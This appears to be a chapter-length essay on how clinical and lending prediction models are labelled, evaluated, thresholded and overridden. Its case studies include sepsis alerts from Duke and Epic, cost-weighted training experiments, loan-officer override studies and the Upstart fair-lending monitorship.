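The results of Sepsis Watch are less well documented than its design. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*, written by a manager who co-led the pilot, reports that the hospital complied with the three-hour treatment steps twice as often during the pilot as in the previous two years. Duke then extended the system to two more hospitals. HIMSS, a health technology association, reports that Sepsis Watch cut Duke's sepsis death rate by 31%, but its page gives no method and promotes the association's own scheme for rating hospitals' records systems. The page also gives conflicting figures for the previous alert. It lists 5.5 false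 alerts for each correct one, which would make about 15% of alerts correct, but puts the share of flagged patients who had sepsis at only 6.8%.

A death rate for sepsis also depends on who counts as having it. Suppose a hospital identifies 100 sepsis patients a month, of whom 10 die. A new alert then leads staff to identify another 50 patients a month with milder sepsis, all of whom would have recovered anyway. The death rate falls from 10% to 6.7%, although the alert has saved nobody. Dutta and colleagues raise this concern about a study that credited Epic's model with fewer deaths.

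The evidence is better for a similar tool in San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared two emergency departments before and after they introduced it, and found that the in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses reported passing the warning to a doctor. This could plausibly explain the drop, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

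### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic built the first version of its model with data from three health systems and gave every hospital the same fixed formula. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model later had problems because Epic had compared its predictions with "nonclinical outcome labels", because it used antibiotics as an input, and because it did not generalize well to new hospitals.

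Billing codes are a common nonclinical label. Hospitals usually assign them after a patient has left, so they show that the patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but not when. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) used billing codes as the label to test the model at five hospitals in Colorado. One member of the team worked for Epic. Under this label, 18% of the hospital stays involved sepsis.

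In the Colorado team's study, Epic's model had an AUC, the ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5, of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score. But Epic's model reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. The model did not run in the emergency departments, which may account for some of the delay. Using antibiotics as an input creates a similar problem. If a patient's score rises because a doctor has prescribed antibiotics, the alert may give that doctor no new information.

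In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published the best-known outside test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which used a definition of sepsis based on SEP-1. According to Dutta and colleagues' summary, the model had an AUC of 0.63 and found only a third of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in outside tests of this version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The choice of label probably explains part of the spread. The study that found 0.83 used billing codes, while the researchers who found 0.47, which is worse than guessing, counted only predictions made before treatment began. But the hospitals also differed. When Wong and colleagues tested the first version at four health systems using a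 single definition, Sepsis-3, its AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of the model, switched the label to Sepsis-3, and replaced the formula with a large set of decision trees. Each hospital trains this version on its own past patients, but Epic still sets the model's structure and inputs. Wong and colleagues write that the new version addressed earlier concerns about the methods. The dispute over Epic's label was about measurement, and published tests by outsiders seem to have done more to end it than any negotiation between clinicians and developers. In August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first.

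Evaluations of the second version have been more favourable. In 2025 Currey and Tarabichi, whose results Dutta and colleagues also report, found an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department of one hospital, against 0.77 for the old version. Wong and colleagues then followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new model beat the old one at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

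The number of alerts is still a burden, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, though they note that this reduces the number of alerts without making any of them more accurate.

Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently, without showing its scores to staff, and judged it by each of the three definitions. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, they found the following:

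| Definition | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The model's AUC is highest under SEP-1, but its share of correct alerts is highest under Sepsis-3. That share depends on how common the disease is, while AUC does not, and SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many patients as Sepsis-3. A vendor and a sceptical nurse could each quote a true figure from this table and reach opposite conclusions. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC stayed about as high when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first lactate test.

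Duke's alerts were right about as often as those of Epic's second version in the study by Wong and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the definitions and thresholds differ, but it suggests that involving clinicians did not make the alarm much more accurate. The clinicians had more effect on what happened after the alarm, because they remembered the pop-ups and assigned one nurse to handle the alerts.

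### Models that relearn the definition

Clinical definitions such as Sepsis-3 avoid the faults of billing codes but can make labels circular. The liver part of the SOFA score, for instance, depends only on bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails:

| Bilirubin (mg/dl) | Liver score |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 | 0 |
| Above 1.2, up to 1.9 | 1 |
| Above 1.9, up to 5.9 | 2 |
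| Above 5.9, up to 11.9 | 3 |
| Above 11.9 | 4 |

Suppose a programmer uses this table to label past patients and then gives a model their bilirubin readings. The model can get every label right by reproducing the table, and it will have learned only what doctors had already written down.

Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, devised a test for this and tried it on the records of 620 intensive care patients in Mannheim, Germany. They used a kind of model that adds up a separate curve for each measurement, so that anyone can see how much each one contributes:

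predicted score = f₁(bilirubin) + f₂(platelets) + f₃(clotting time) + …

The researchers first look for the simplest model of this kind that reproduces the labels almost exactly. They then add the other measurements and check whether the curves for these go flat, meaning the added measurements contribute nothing. If such a model exists and the added curves are flat, the measurements in the simple model define the label. The table shows how much of the variation in the labels the models could explain with and without those measurements.

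| Label | Defining measurements | Explained without them | Explained with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney score | Creatinine and urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 6% | 98% |

In the Sepsis-3 test, "suspected infection" meant that doctors had given antibiotics and taken blood cultures. Sepsis-3 also requires a SOFA score of at least two, but these patients were so ill that all but 522 of the 28,122 observations with a suspected infection met that condition. The sepsis label therefore depended almost entirely on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and blood cultures.

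Hagmann and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the liver score from 43 measurements, and it was right 97% of the time. When they hid the bilirubin readings during testing, the network gave nearly everyone a score of 0, and its accuracy fell to 76%, roughly the share of patients whose true score was 0. A hospital that had not yet received a patient's bilirubin result would nearly always get a reassuring score of 0, whatever the state of the patient's liver. The researchers argue that the network had failed to learn other patterns that might have helped. But a second network, trained without bilirubin from the start, also reached only 76%, so there may have been little else to learn.

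These experiments used measurements and labels from the same moment, whereas a sepsis alert has to predict sepsis hours ahead. Hagmann and colleagues expect the same problem in alerts, because patients' readings change slowly and developers often fill gaps in the records with the last known value. They did not test this. The practice they criticise is common. In a review they cite, 21 of 22 studies on predicting sepsis took their labels from rules such as Sepsis-3.

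How much a circular label matters depends on what the hospital wants. Sepsis Watch also used antibiotic orders and lactate tests because they improved its predictions, so some of the same criticism of Epic's first version applies to it. But Duke wanted staff to complete the treatment steps that SEP-1 requires, and even a late alert helps with that. A hospital that hopes to catch cases its doctors would miss needs a label that doesn't depend on the doctors' suspicions.

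Hagmann and colleagues propose two remedies. A developer can train a model to forecast the measurements themselves and then apply the definition to the forecast, or take the labels from a source separate from the inputs. The Mannheim hospital tried the second approach. *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy in Early Diagnosis* (Schamoni, Hagmann and Riezler, 2022) describes a questionnaire that senior intensive care doctors filled in at 2 p.m. every day. They chose a diagnosis for each patient on a five-point scale, from neither inflammation nor sepsis to septic shock, and relied on their own experience rather than on the formal criteria alone.

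With these labels, the best model had an AUC of 0.78 four hours before sepsis began. That is lower than the scores for Epic's second version, but the task was harder because Schamoni and colleagues excluded everyone who had sepsis within two days of arriving in intensive care. The method takes senior doctors' time every day, and at first it could place the onset only within a 24-hour window. The labels are also only partly independent, because the doctors looked at many of the same test results as the model and knew the official definitions.

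Even good expert labels record only the experts' conclusions. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, observed managers at a major American hospital as they evaluated five AI tools for radiology. All five tools had high accuracy scores against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations when the hospital tried them out. The managers realized that the labels captured what the paper calls "know-what", the answer an expert gives, even though that answer was often uncertain. Radiologists deal with this uncertainty through "know-how", the practical methods they use to investigate a doubtful case, which the tools lacked.

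The nurses at Duke began reading through the patient's chart before they called a physician about an alert, so that they could describe the whole case and answer questions. The design team had not asked them to do this.

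## Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Duke's clinicians chose their sepsis threshold by reviewing charts. A hospital can also calculate a threshold if its clinicians can say how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has pneumonia with probability p. Let C_FP be the harm from a false alarm (a "false positive") and C_FN the harm from a missed case (a "false negative"), and assume that correct decisions cause no harm.

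If the doctor treats the patient, there is a probability of 1 − p that the treatment is unnecessary, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the doctor waits, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Treating is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In the main example in *Misaligned by Design*, missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for treating is therefore 1 / (1 + 99), or a 1% chance of pneumonia. For a patient with a 5% chance, treating has an expected loss of 0.95 × 1, or 0.95, and waiting has an expected loss of 0.05 × 99, or 4.95. The doctor should treat, even though the patient probably does not have pneumonia.

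Only the ratio of the two costs matters:

| One missed case is as bad as | Act above |
|---|---|
| 1 false alarm | 50% |
| 4 false alarms | 20% |
| 9 false alarms | 10% |
| 19 false alarms | 5% |
| 99 false alarms | 1% |

The formula can also be used to work out the ratio that an existing threshold implies. A ward that pages a nurse at 15% implicitly treats a missed patient as five to six times as bad as a false alarm. Clinicians who find it hard to put a number on a missed case may find it easier to judge whether that ratio looks wrong.

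The formula gives every false alarm the same weight. On a hospital ward, the twentieth false alarm of the night probably does more harm than the first, because of alert fatigue. When a model chooses among several diseases, a single threshold isn't enough. The system has to calculate the expected harm of each possible answer and pick the one with the lowest.

### Calibrated scores

The calculation works only if the model's probabilities are right. A model is calibrated if, among all the patients to whom it gives a 5% chance of pneumonia, about 5% have it, and likewise for every other score. Suppose only one in 200 of the patients who score 5% has pneumonia. The average harm per patient is then 0.995 from treating and 0.495 from waiting, so a hospital that acts on every score above 1% will treat these patients even though waiting would do less harm.

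A high AUC does not guarantee calibration. If a developer halved every probability, the ranking of patients and the AUC would stay the same, but the threshold would be wrong.

With a calibrated score, experts can change how they weigh missed cases against false alarms without retraining the model. For example, if a hospital's doctors decide that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than 99 times, someone raises the threshold from 1% to 5%. The model can stay the same because a patient's chance of having pneumonia does not depend on how bad it would be to miss it. Two hospitals that weigh the errors differently can also use the same model. If the developers had built that judgment into training, they would have to retrain the model for each hospital or work backwards from its outputs to the underlying probabilities.

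A model calibrated in one setting can be miscalibrated in another. Suppose developers train a model at a hospital where 1% of X-rays show pneumonia, then sell it to a hospital where 4% show it. A standard correction based on Bayes' rule would raise a score of 5% to about 18%, if pneumonia looks the same on X-rays at both hospitals. A buyer needs to check the scores against its own patients before relying on a calculated threshold.

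### Adding the costs during training or afterwards

Developers often build the costs into training anyway, as weights in the loss function. With two possible answers and a weight of 99, a model that has correctly learned that a patient has a probability q of pneumonia does best to output

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

which turns 1% into 50% and 5% into 84%. If the system then picks whichever answer has the higher output, it makes the same decisions as an ordinary model with a threshold of 1%. In theory, then, it should not matter when the costs enter. It does matter if one method leaves the model knowing less about X-rays.

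The economists David Autor, Andrew Caplin, Daniel Martin and Philip Marx tested this in *Misaligned by Design* by training neural networks to classify 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with a single disease or with no finding. In "weighted training", one disease counted 99 times as much as any other answer throughout training. In "ex post weighting", they trained the network with the ordinary loss, then applied the 99-to-1 weights to its outputs with a formula like the one above. They trained each version five times, for 40 passes through the images (epochs), and scored both by the weighted loss on images kept out of training. Weighted training had an apparent advantage because it had trained on that measure.

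They repeated the comparison with a different kind of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs of everyday things. They put the extra weight on the hardest category in each, cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. The table shows averages over the five runs. The last column gives a score for the final decisions, with each correct answer counted by its weight.

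| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weighted afterwards | Reduction in loss | Improvement in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
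| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

For pneumonia, applying the weights after training gave a lower loss than weighted training at every epoch and in every run. In every other row except infiltration, the worst run with weights applied afterwards beat the best run of weighted training. The networks reached their best pneumonia results within the first ten epochs, so longer training would probably not have removed the difference.

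The effect on decisions was much smaller, and for two of the diseases there was none. Even the 5.8% for pneumonia is somewhat uncertain. Only 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia, and if the test images had the same share, the figure is based on about 55 X-rays.

The economists also tried ignoring the relative seriousness of missed cases and false alarms altogether. For pneumonia, that did worse than weighted training. A developer who takes the weights out of the loss function has to make sure somebody accounts for the relative seriousness of the two errors later.

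They explain that a model does two jobs, learning to tell X-rays apart and choosing an answer, and that heavy weights help with the choice but reduce the reward for learning. In an invented example, a model sees 100 X-rays, half of which show pneumonia, and at first cannot tell them apart. It then learns to split them into a group of 50 in which 20% have pneumonia and another 50 in which 80% do. Under the ordinary loss, this cuts the average loss by 28%. Under 99-to-1 weights it cuts the loss by only 15%, because the best output was 99% for every X-ray before the split and is still at least 96% for both groups after it. Training adjusts a model by following the slope of the loss, and the weights flatten that slope. If only missed pneumonia counted, the model could get a perfect score by answering "pneumonia" every time, and nothing in training would push it to use the X-ray.

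A more ordinary explanation is that weighting makes training noisier, because a few images count for so much. The economists doubt this, since the model trained without weighting should then have scored better even without the later adjustment. Their argument does not seem decisive, because an unadjusted model gives answers suited to cases where both kinds of error matter equally. It could therefore score worse on a weighted measure however well it had learned. The finding is better supported than the explanation for it.

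The experiments covered only classification with a fixed set of answers, not systems that make a series of decisions or interact with people. An earlier study by three of the four economists treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found effects in the same direction but too small to matter much in practice. A hospital alert is usually a yes-or-no question too, so its accuracy may hardly depend on where the costs enter. The experiments also took the ratio of 99 as given. If one doctor says 20 and another says 200, their thresholds are 4.8% and 0.5%, and the choice of training method can't settle which is right.

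### Who should decide what

Clinicians and developers can divide this part of the specification fairly cleanly. Weighing the harm of a missed pneumonia against that of an unnecessary course of antibiotics is a value judgement, as philosophers of science have argued about error costs in general, and clinicians are better placed than engineers to make it. Whether to include the costs in the loss function or in a later step is a technical question, which developers can settle by testing both.

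A doctor who asks for "more weight on missed cases" should therefore be able to get fewer missed cases, but has no particular reason to insist on changing the loss function. In return, the developers should show that the scores are calibrated on local patients and tell the clinicians how many alarms a night each threshold would produce. They also have to let the hospital change the threshold. If a vendor supplies only alerts, with a threshold the hospital cannot see or change, the vendor has decided how to weigh missed cases against false alarms.

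### Overrides as a second setting of the costs

After a model goes into use, the staff who act on it can change the relative weight of missed cases and false alarms by overriding it. Lending is a good example because lenders record both their decisions and the outcomes. A missed case is a loan to someone who defaults, and a false alarm is the rejection of someone who would have repaid. If a bad loan costs nine times as much as a lost good customer, the lender should reject anyone with more than a 10% chance of default. If its loan officers regularly approve applicants with up to a 20% chance, they are acting as though a bad loan costs only four times as much.

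The officers may instead have information that the model lacks. Perhaps the applicant has just won a large contract, and the true risk is 5%. That override corrects the risk estimate without changing the costs, but it looks the same in the lender's records.

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) describes a 2018–19 field experiment that found signs of both. The researchers worked with Credit2B, a company that scores businesses for suppliers who let customers pay later. Its neural network predicted whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider to adjust the limit and told them to use it for their "expertise and private information". The other suppliers saw only the recommendation, though many could already depart from it to some extent.

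Suppliers with the slider moved further from the recommendations but did not lend more overall. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases. Over the next two months, their late payments fell 13% more than those of suppliers without it. The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model had little data. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones on social media.

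The slider made late payment worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. But suppliers who had it also saw a 68% larger increase in total orders. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may weigh future sales against credit risk, while the model was trained on late payment alone. If so, these overrides reflected a different view of the costs, arguably a reasonable one for a company seeking sales. But the order figures do not show which customers placed the extra orders, so this trade-off is only a plausible reading. The researchers also had to infer from the amounts lent whether suppliers used the slider, and they did not register their subgroup comparisons in advance. Costello sat on the company's advisory board.

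Later studies support the idea that people help most when they add information. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators worked with an already accurate algorithm. Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that evaluators who could see the main factors behind each recommendation did not override the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to override, especially those where the factors seemed to contradict one another. This reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad approvals. Evaluators who disagreed with the algorithm too often made the decisions worse.

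At LendingClub, an American online lender, human reviewers checked a random subset of borrowers. *Second Opinions* found that they charged higher interest rates than the algorithm did to borrowers with identical credit profiles. It also found that their changes helped predict defaults, so the reviewers had apparently noticed real risks. *Second Opinions* adds that some of the increases may have been plain caution, which would mean the reviewers gave more weight than the algorithm did to avoiding missed defaults.

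Loan officers' own incentives can also change what each kind of error costs them. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied an experiment in which a bank began paying some officers by the volume of loans they made. Rejecting an application now cost these officers pay, and they made 31% more loans. The default rate rose by 24%, although the borrowers looked no different on paper.

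*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) finds that information and incentives had opposite effects on loan officers' decisions at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. An AI model recommends whether to lend, how much, and on what terms. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision. On the loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes added to profit on average. They added more when the officers' notes recorded information not easily available to the model, such as help from the borrower's family or the story behind a lawsuit. They added less when the officer and borrower came from the same home town, when the officer had approved fewer loans than colleagues, and during the busiest hours.

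In July 2024 the company began to count loan quality explicitly in evaluating its officers. After that, the pressure to approve loans did less damage and the officers' extra information became more valuable, but tiredness and distrust of the algorithm did more harm. These are correlations, and the profit the AI's own terms would have earned is an estimate. The study also covers only approved loans, so it cannot show whether the officers were right to turn people away.

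People would not necessarily do better without the model. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human and algorithmic decisions on car loans in a randomised experiment. The algorithm's loans made 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on complex ones and where their own interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

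In Kenya, practitioners interviewed for *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) said that credit staff used their discretion to add business rules or "political reasoning" to the scores. Model developers and credit staff exchanged feedback and considered remedies such as more data, but they still differed in how much risk they were willing to take.

Lu advises banks to set rules for who may override and when, and to regularly review how overrides affect both kinds of error. The review will be much more useful if officers have to give a reason for each override, as they do at the Chinese company. If the reasons are mostly new facts about borrowers, the developers can try to collect those facts for the model. If officers keep approving people just above the threshold because they think the lender is too cautious, managers can either move the threshold for everyone or tell the officers to stop.

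## How much accuracy a lender should give up to reduce racial disparities

Loan officers can override a model one decision at a time, but a lender that wants to approve more Black applicants overall usually has to change the model itself, and the new model may be slightly less accurate. From 2020 to 2024, Upstart, an American online lending platform, disagreed with a team of fair-lending specialists about how much accuracy it should give up. Both sides accepted what the model was predicting, unlike the teams that searched for a prediction target for car loans.

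### The complaint and the agreement

Upstart finds and assesses borrowers, while banks and investors fund the loans and pay Upstart a fee for each accepted loan. Its model estimates how likely an applicant is to default and how likely they are to repay early. Early repayment reduces the interest investors earn. A pricing program converts these estimates into an interest rate. If the rate is above every eligible lender's maximum, Upstart rejects the applicant.

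The model also used information about where applicants had studied. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published *Educational Redlining*. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the group concluded that people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. Five senators wrote to the company, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, joined the talks.

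Before any outside testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the incomes for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group, so that on average these colleges counted the same as others. If graduates of one such college earn 10% more than the average for that group of colleges, the model treats the college as 10% above the average for all colleges. The specialists tested only the changed model, so they could not tell how much difference the changes had made.

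On 1 December 2020 the company and the two groups signed the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020). Its main terms were:

- Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, would act as a neutral monitor. Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for the work, whatever the findings.
- The monitor would get the data it needed for its tests, but Upstart could withhold source code and details of its algorithms that the monitor did not reasonably need.
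- All parties could comment on drafts. The monitor had the final say over the reports, but could not publish Upstart's specific test results.
- Upstart would adopt the monitor's recommendations within a "commercially reasonable time". It could choose its own technical methods if they improved fairness as much.
- The two groups would not sue Upstart over discrimination on its platform while the agreement lasted.

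Relman Colfax brought in a machine learning firm, Sentrana, and Bernard Siskin, a statistician at the consultancy BLDS. The team published four reports, in April 2021, November 2021, September 2022 and March 2024.

### Measuring the approval gap

The monitor's main test came from the law on disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. At the time, federal rules applied this principle under both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers lending in general, and the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. It involves three steps:

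1. Does the model put a protected group, such as Black applicants, at a disproportionate disadvantage?
2. If so, does the model serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting who will repay?
3. If it does, is there a less discriminatory alternative, meaning a different model that serves the need about as well with smaller gaps between groups?

A lender that could use such an alternative but keeps its old model may be breaking the law.

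For the first step, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) used the adverse impact ratio, which is the approval rate for the protected group divided by the rate for a comparison group, here non-Hispanic White applicants. Lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not know applicants' race, so the figures relied on estimates from surnames and addresses.

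Suppose a lender approves 45% of Black applicants and 52% of White applicants. The ratio is 0.45 / 0.52, or 0.87. The monitor treated any statistically significant gap with a ratio below 0.90 as large enough to require a search for alternatives, and Upstart adopted that line. But Upstart also developed a newer search method, in which a second model looks for disparities in the first one's results and feeds them back into training. It planned to use this method to reduce approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80. With White approvals at 52%, the rules work like this:

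| Black applicants approved | Ratio | What Upstart does |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.92 | No search required |
| 45% | 0.87 | Searches with a more traditional method |
| 41% | 0.79 | Searches with the newer method |

The lender in the example could therefore satisfy Upstart's policy without trying the method that Upstart considered more effective. To reach a ratio of 0.90, it would have to approve 46.8% of Black applicants, or 18 more per thousand. Upstart attributed its lower threshold to the newer method's operating costs. The monitor recommended using the method whenever the ratio was below 0.90, provided the method worked as well as Upstart believed, but never checked whether it did.

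The 0.80 figure comes from a rule of thumb that American regulators use for hiring. Relman Colfax argued for a stricter standard in lending because a lender can fairly easily build an alternative to an automated model and measure its effects, which an employer can rarely do with a hiring test.

Setting a threshold also lets a lender accept more alternative models. In an example from the 2021 report, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the one for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A lender that worries only about ratios below 0.90 could accept this model, but one that refused to let any group's ratio fall would have to reject it.

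The monitor found a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants in early 2021 and again in later data, but not for any other group it tested. Differences in interest rates were too small to count under its rules. The monitor also found no evidence that any single input, including the education data, worked mainly as a stand-in for race, although it could not check the combinations of inputs that the model creates internally. Relman Colfax stressed that a low ratio does not prove a violation, because the comparison does not account for applicants' ability to repay, and said it often finds such gaps in other lenders' models.

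### The search for an alternative

To look for alternatives, the monitor trained many versions of Upstart's model, leaving out different combinations of inputs and adjusting the training settings. It would not recommend a version that created a large new gap for another group, significantly widened an existing large one, or became much less accurate for some groups than for others. Most versions failed because they lost too much accuracy or did not improve the ratios.

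Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) concentrates on two versions. It measures accuracy in points of error on a confidential scale that combines default and early repayment, so outsiders cannot convert the points into percentages. Compared with the model Upstart was using (the baseline), the estimates were:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
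| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

The monitor, Relman Colfax, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its baseline model before Relman Colfax finished the analysis. Relman Colfax therefore recommended a procedure for future models. Upstart accepted nearly all of it but rejected the test for deciding whether an alternative was accurate enough.

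### Two tests of the same model

Upstart estimates how well a model will do on new borrowers by splitting its past loans into equal parts, called folds. It trains the model on all but one fold, measures the error on the remaining one, and repeats this until it has tested the model on every fold. The average error is the model's score.

That average would change if Upstart used different loans. The monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points from five folds, so a new average would have about a 68% chance of landing within 10 points of the old one. The monitor proposed treating an alternative model as good enough if its average fell within that range. Model 2 passed and Model 4 did not.

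Upstart tested both models on the same folds, subtracted one model's error from the other's on each fold, and checked whether the average difference could be due to chance.

An invented example shows how one alternative can pass the monitor's test and fail Upstart's:

| Fold | Baseline's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 974 | 4 |
| 2 | 985 | 991 | 6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
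| 4 | 1,015 | 1,019 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,030 | 1,036 | 6 |
| Average | 1,000 | 1,005 | 5 |
| Standard error | 10.6 | 10.8 | 0.4 |

The baseline's range is 989.4 to 1,010.6. The alternative's average of 1,005 is well inside that range, so it passes the monitor's test. But the alternative did worse than the baseline on every fold, and the average difference of 5 is about 11 times its standard error. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the alternative fails Upstart's test.

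The results differ because some folds contain borrowers who are harder to predict, and both models do badly on those. Subtracting one error from the other removes most of that shared variation:

variance of the difference = variance of baseline + variance of alternative − 2 × covariance

In the example this is 562.5 + 578.5 − 2 × 570 = 1.

Upstart's method is better for finding out whether an alternative model is less accurate on loans like these. It cannot show whether the loss matters, because with enough data it will detect even a trivial difference. The monitor wanted to allow losses too small to matter in practice, but the range it allows shrinks as Upstart does more testing. Upstart said it normally used at least 15 folds. With 15, the range would be about 5 points and Model 2 would barely pass. With still more testing, Model 2 would fail even though its loans would perform exactly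 as before.

### The case for each side

Relman Colfax argued that Upstart had already accepted this uncertainty by using a model whose error might be 10 points higher than expected. This argument is not wholly convincing, because an investor can accept returns that vary between 8% and 12% from year to year and still object to a change that lowers them by half a point every year.

The monitor got better evidence by testing on later loans. It trained a simplified baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's. On loans from the first quarter of 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better on two of the five parts of that data. A difference that largely disappears within a few months is a weak reason to reject a fairer model. But the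 test covered only one quarter, and the monitor's use of data up to 2021 to decide which inputs to leave out may have affected the comparison.

Relman Colfax also worried that under Upstart's rule, a lender's search for alternatives could become "window-dressing". Developers tune a baseline to do as well as possible on one measure of accuracy, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse on it, and a lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt one. Some other lenders accept a fall of up to about 5% in their chosen measure, sometimes because they would tolerate the same fall in a routine check before rebuilding a model.

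The monitor's position had some legal support. Under the official commentary on the lending rules at the time, the test was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less discriminatory means, and bank examiners' guidance referred to alternatives that were "approximately equally effective". But some courts had required an "equally effective" alternative. Relman Colfax knew of no court decision about a comparable choice between models and accepted that a judge might rule for Upstart.

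Upstart's best argument was that it depends on outside banks and investors, who choose it for its accuracy and can take their money elsewhere. A bank that lends its own money, by contrast, can decide to earn a little less. Upstart usually updated its model only if the new version reduced error by at least one point, so 4.8 points was meaningful by its own standards.

The monitor's estimates of the business effects did not clearly favour either side. Upstart would have collected more fees under Model 2, because more people would have accepted loans. But its partners' expected profit would have been 3.6% lower, and their annual return 0.45 percentage points lower. Over time, those losses could have hurt Upstart too. Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might treat these figures as evidence against Model 2.

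But the estimates assumed that the baseline's predictions were exact, which favoured the baseline. The monitor had found signs that the baseline overestimated defaults, and nobody could know how the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Model 2 was also about as good as the baseline at identifying people who would default, which makes it less likely that it would have left more borrowers with debts they could not repay. Much of its extra error may therefore have come from predicting early repayment, which matters to investors but does borrowers little harm.

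More evidence could have settled part of the dispute. Upstart could have priced a random share of its loans with an alternative model and compared the returns. But many of its loans run for three or five years, and Upstart had replaced the baseline model before the monitor could finish even a study of past data. Evidence could not show how much of investors' profit a company should give up so that more Black applicants get loans, because that is a question of values.

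### No tie-breaker

The agreement defined the monitor's recommendations as alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness" and meet any other legitimate business need. It did not specify how close an alternative's predictiveness had to be to the original model's.

The agreement also gave no arbitrator or expert panel the power to choose between the two tests. The monitor could publish its view, and Upstart had promised on paper to follow its recommendations. If the company refused, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund and its partner could end the agreement and regain their right to sue over discrimination. But every party had promised not to go to court to enforce the agreement itself, so Upstart kept the power to decide.

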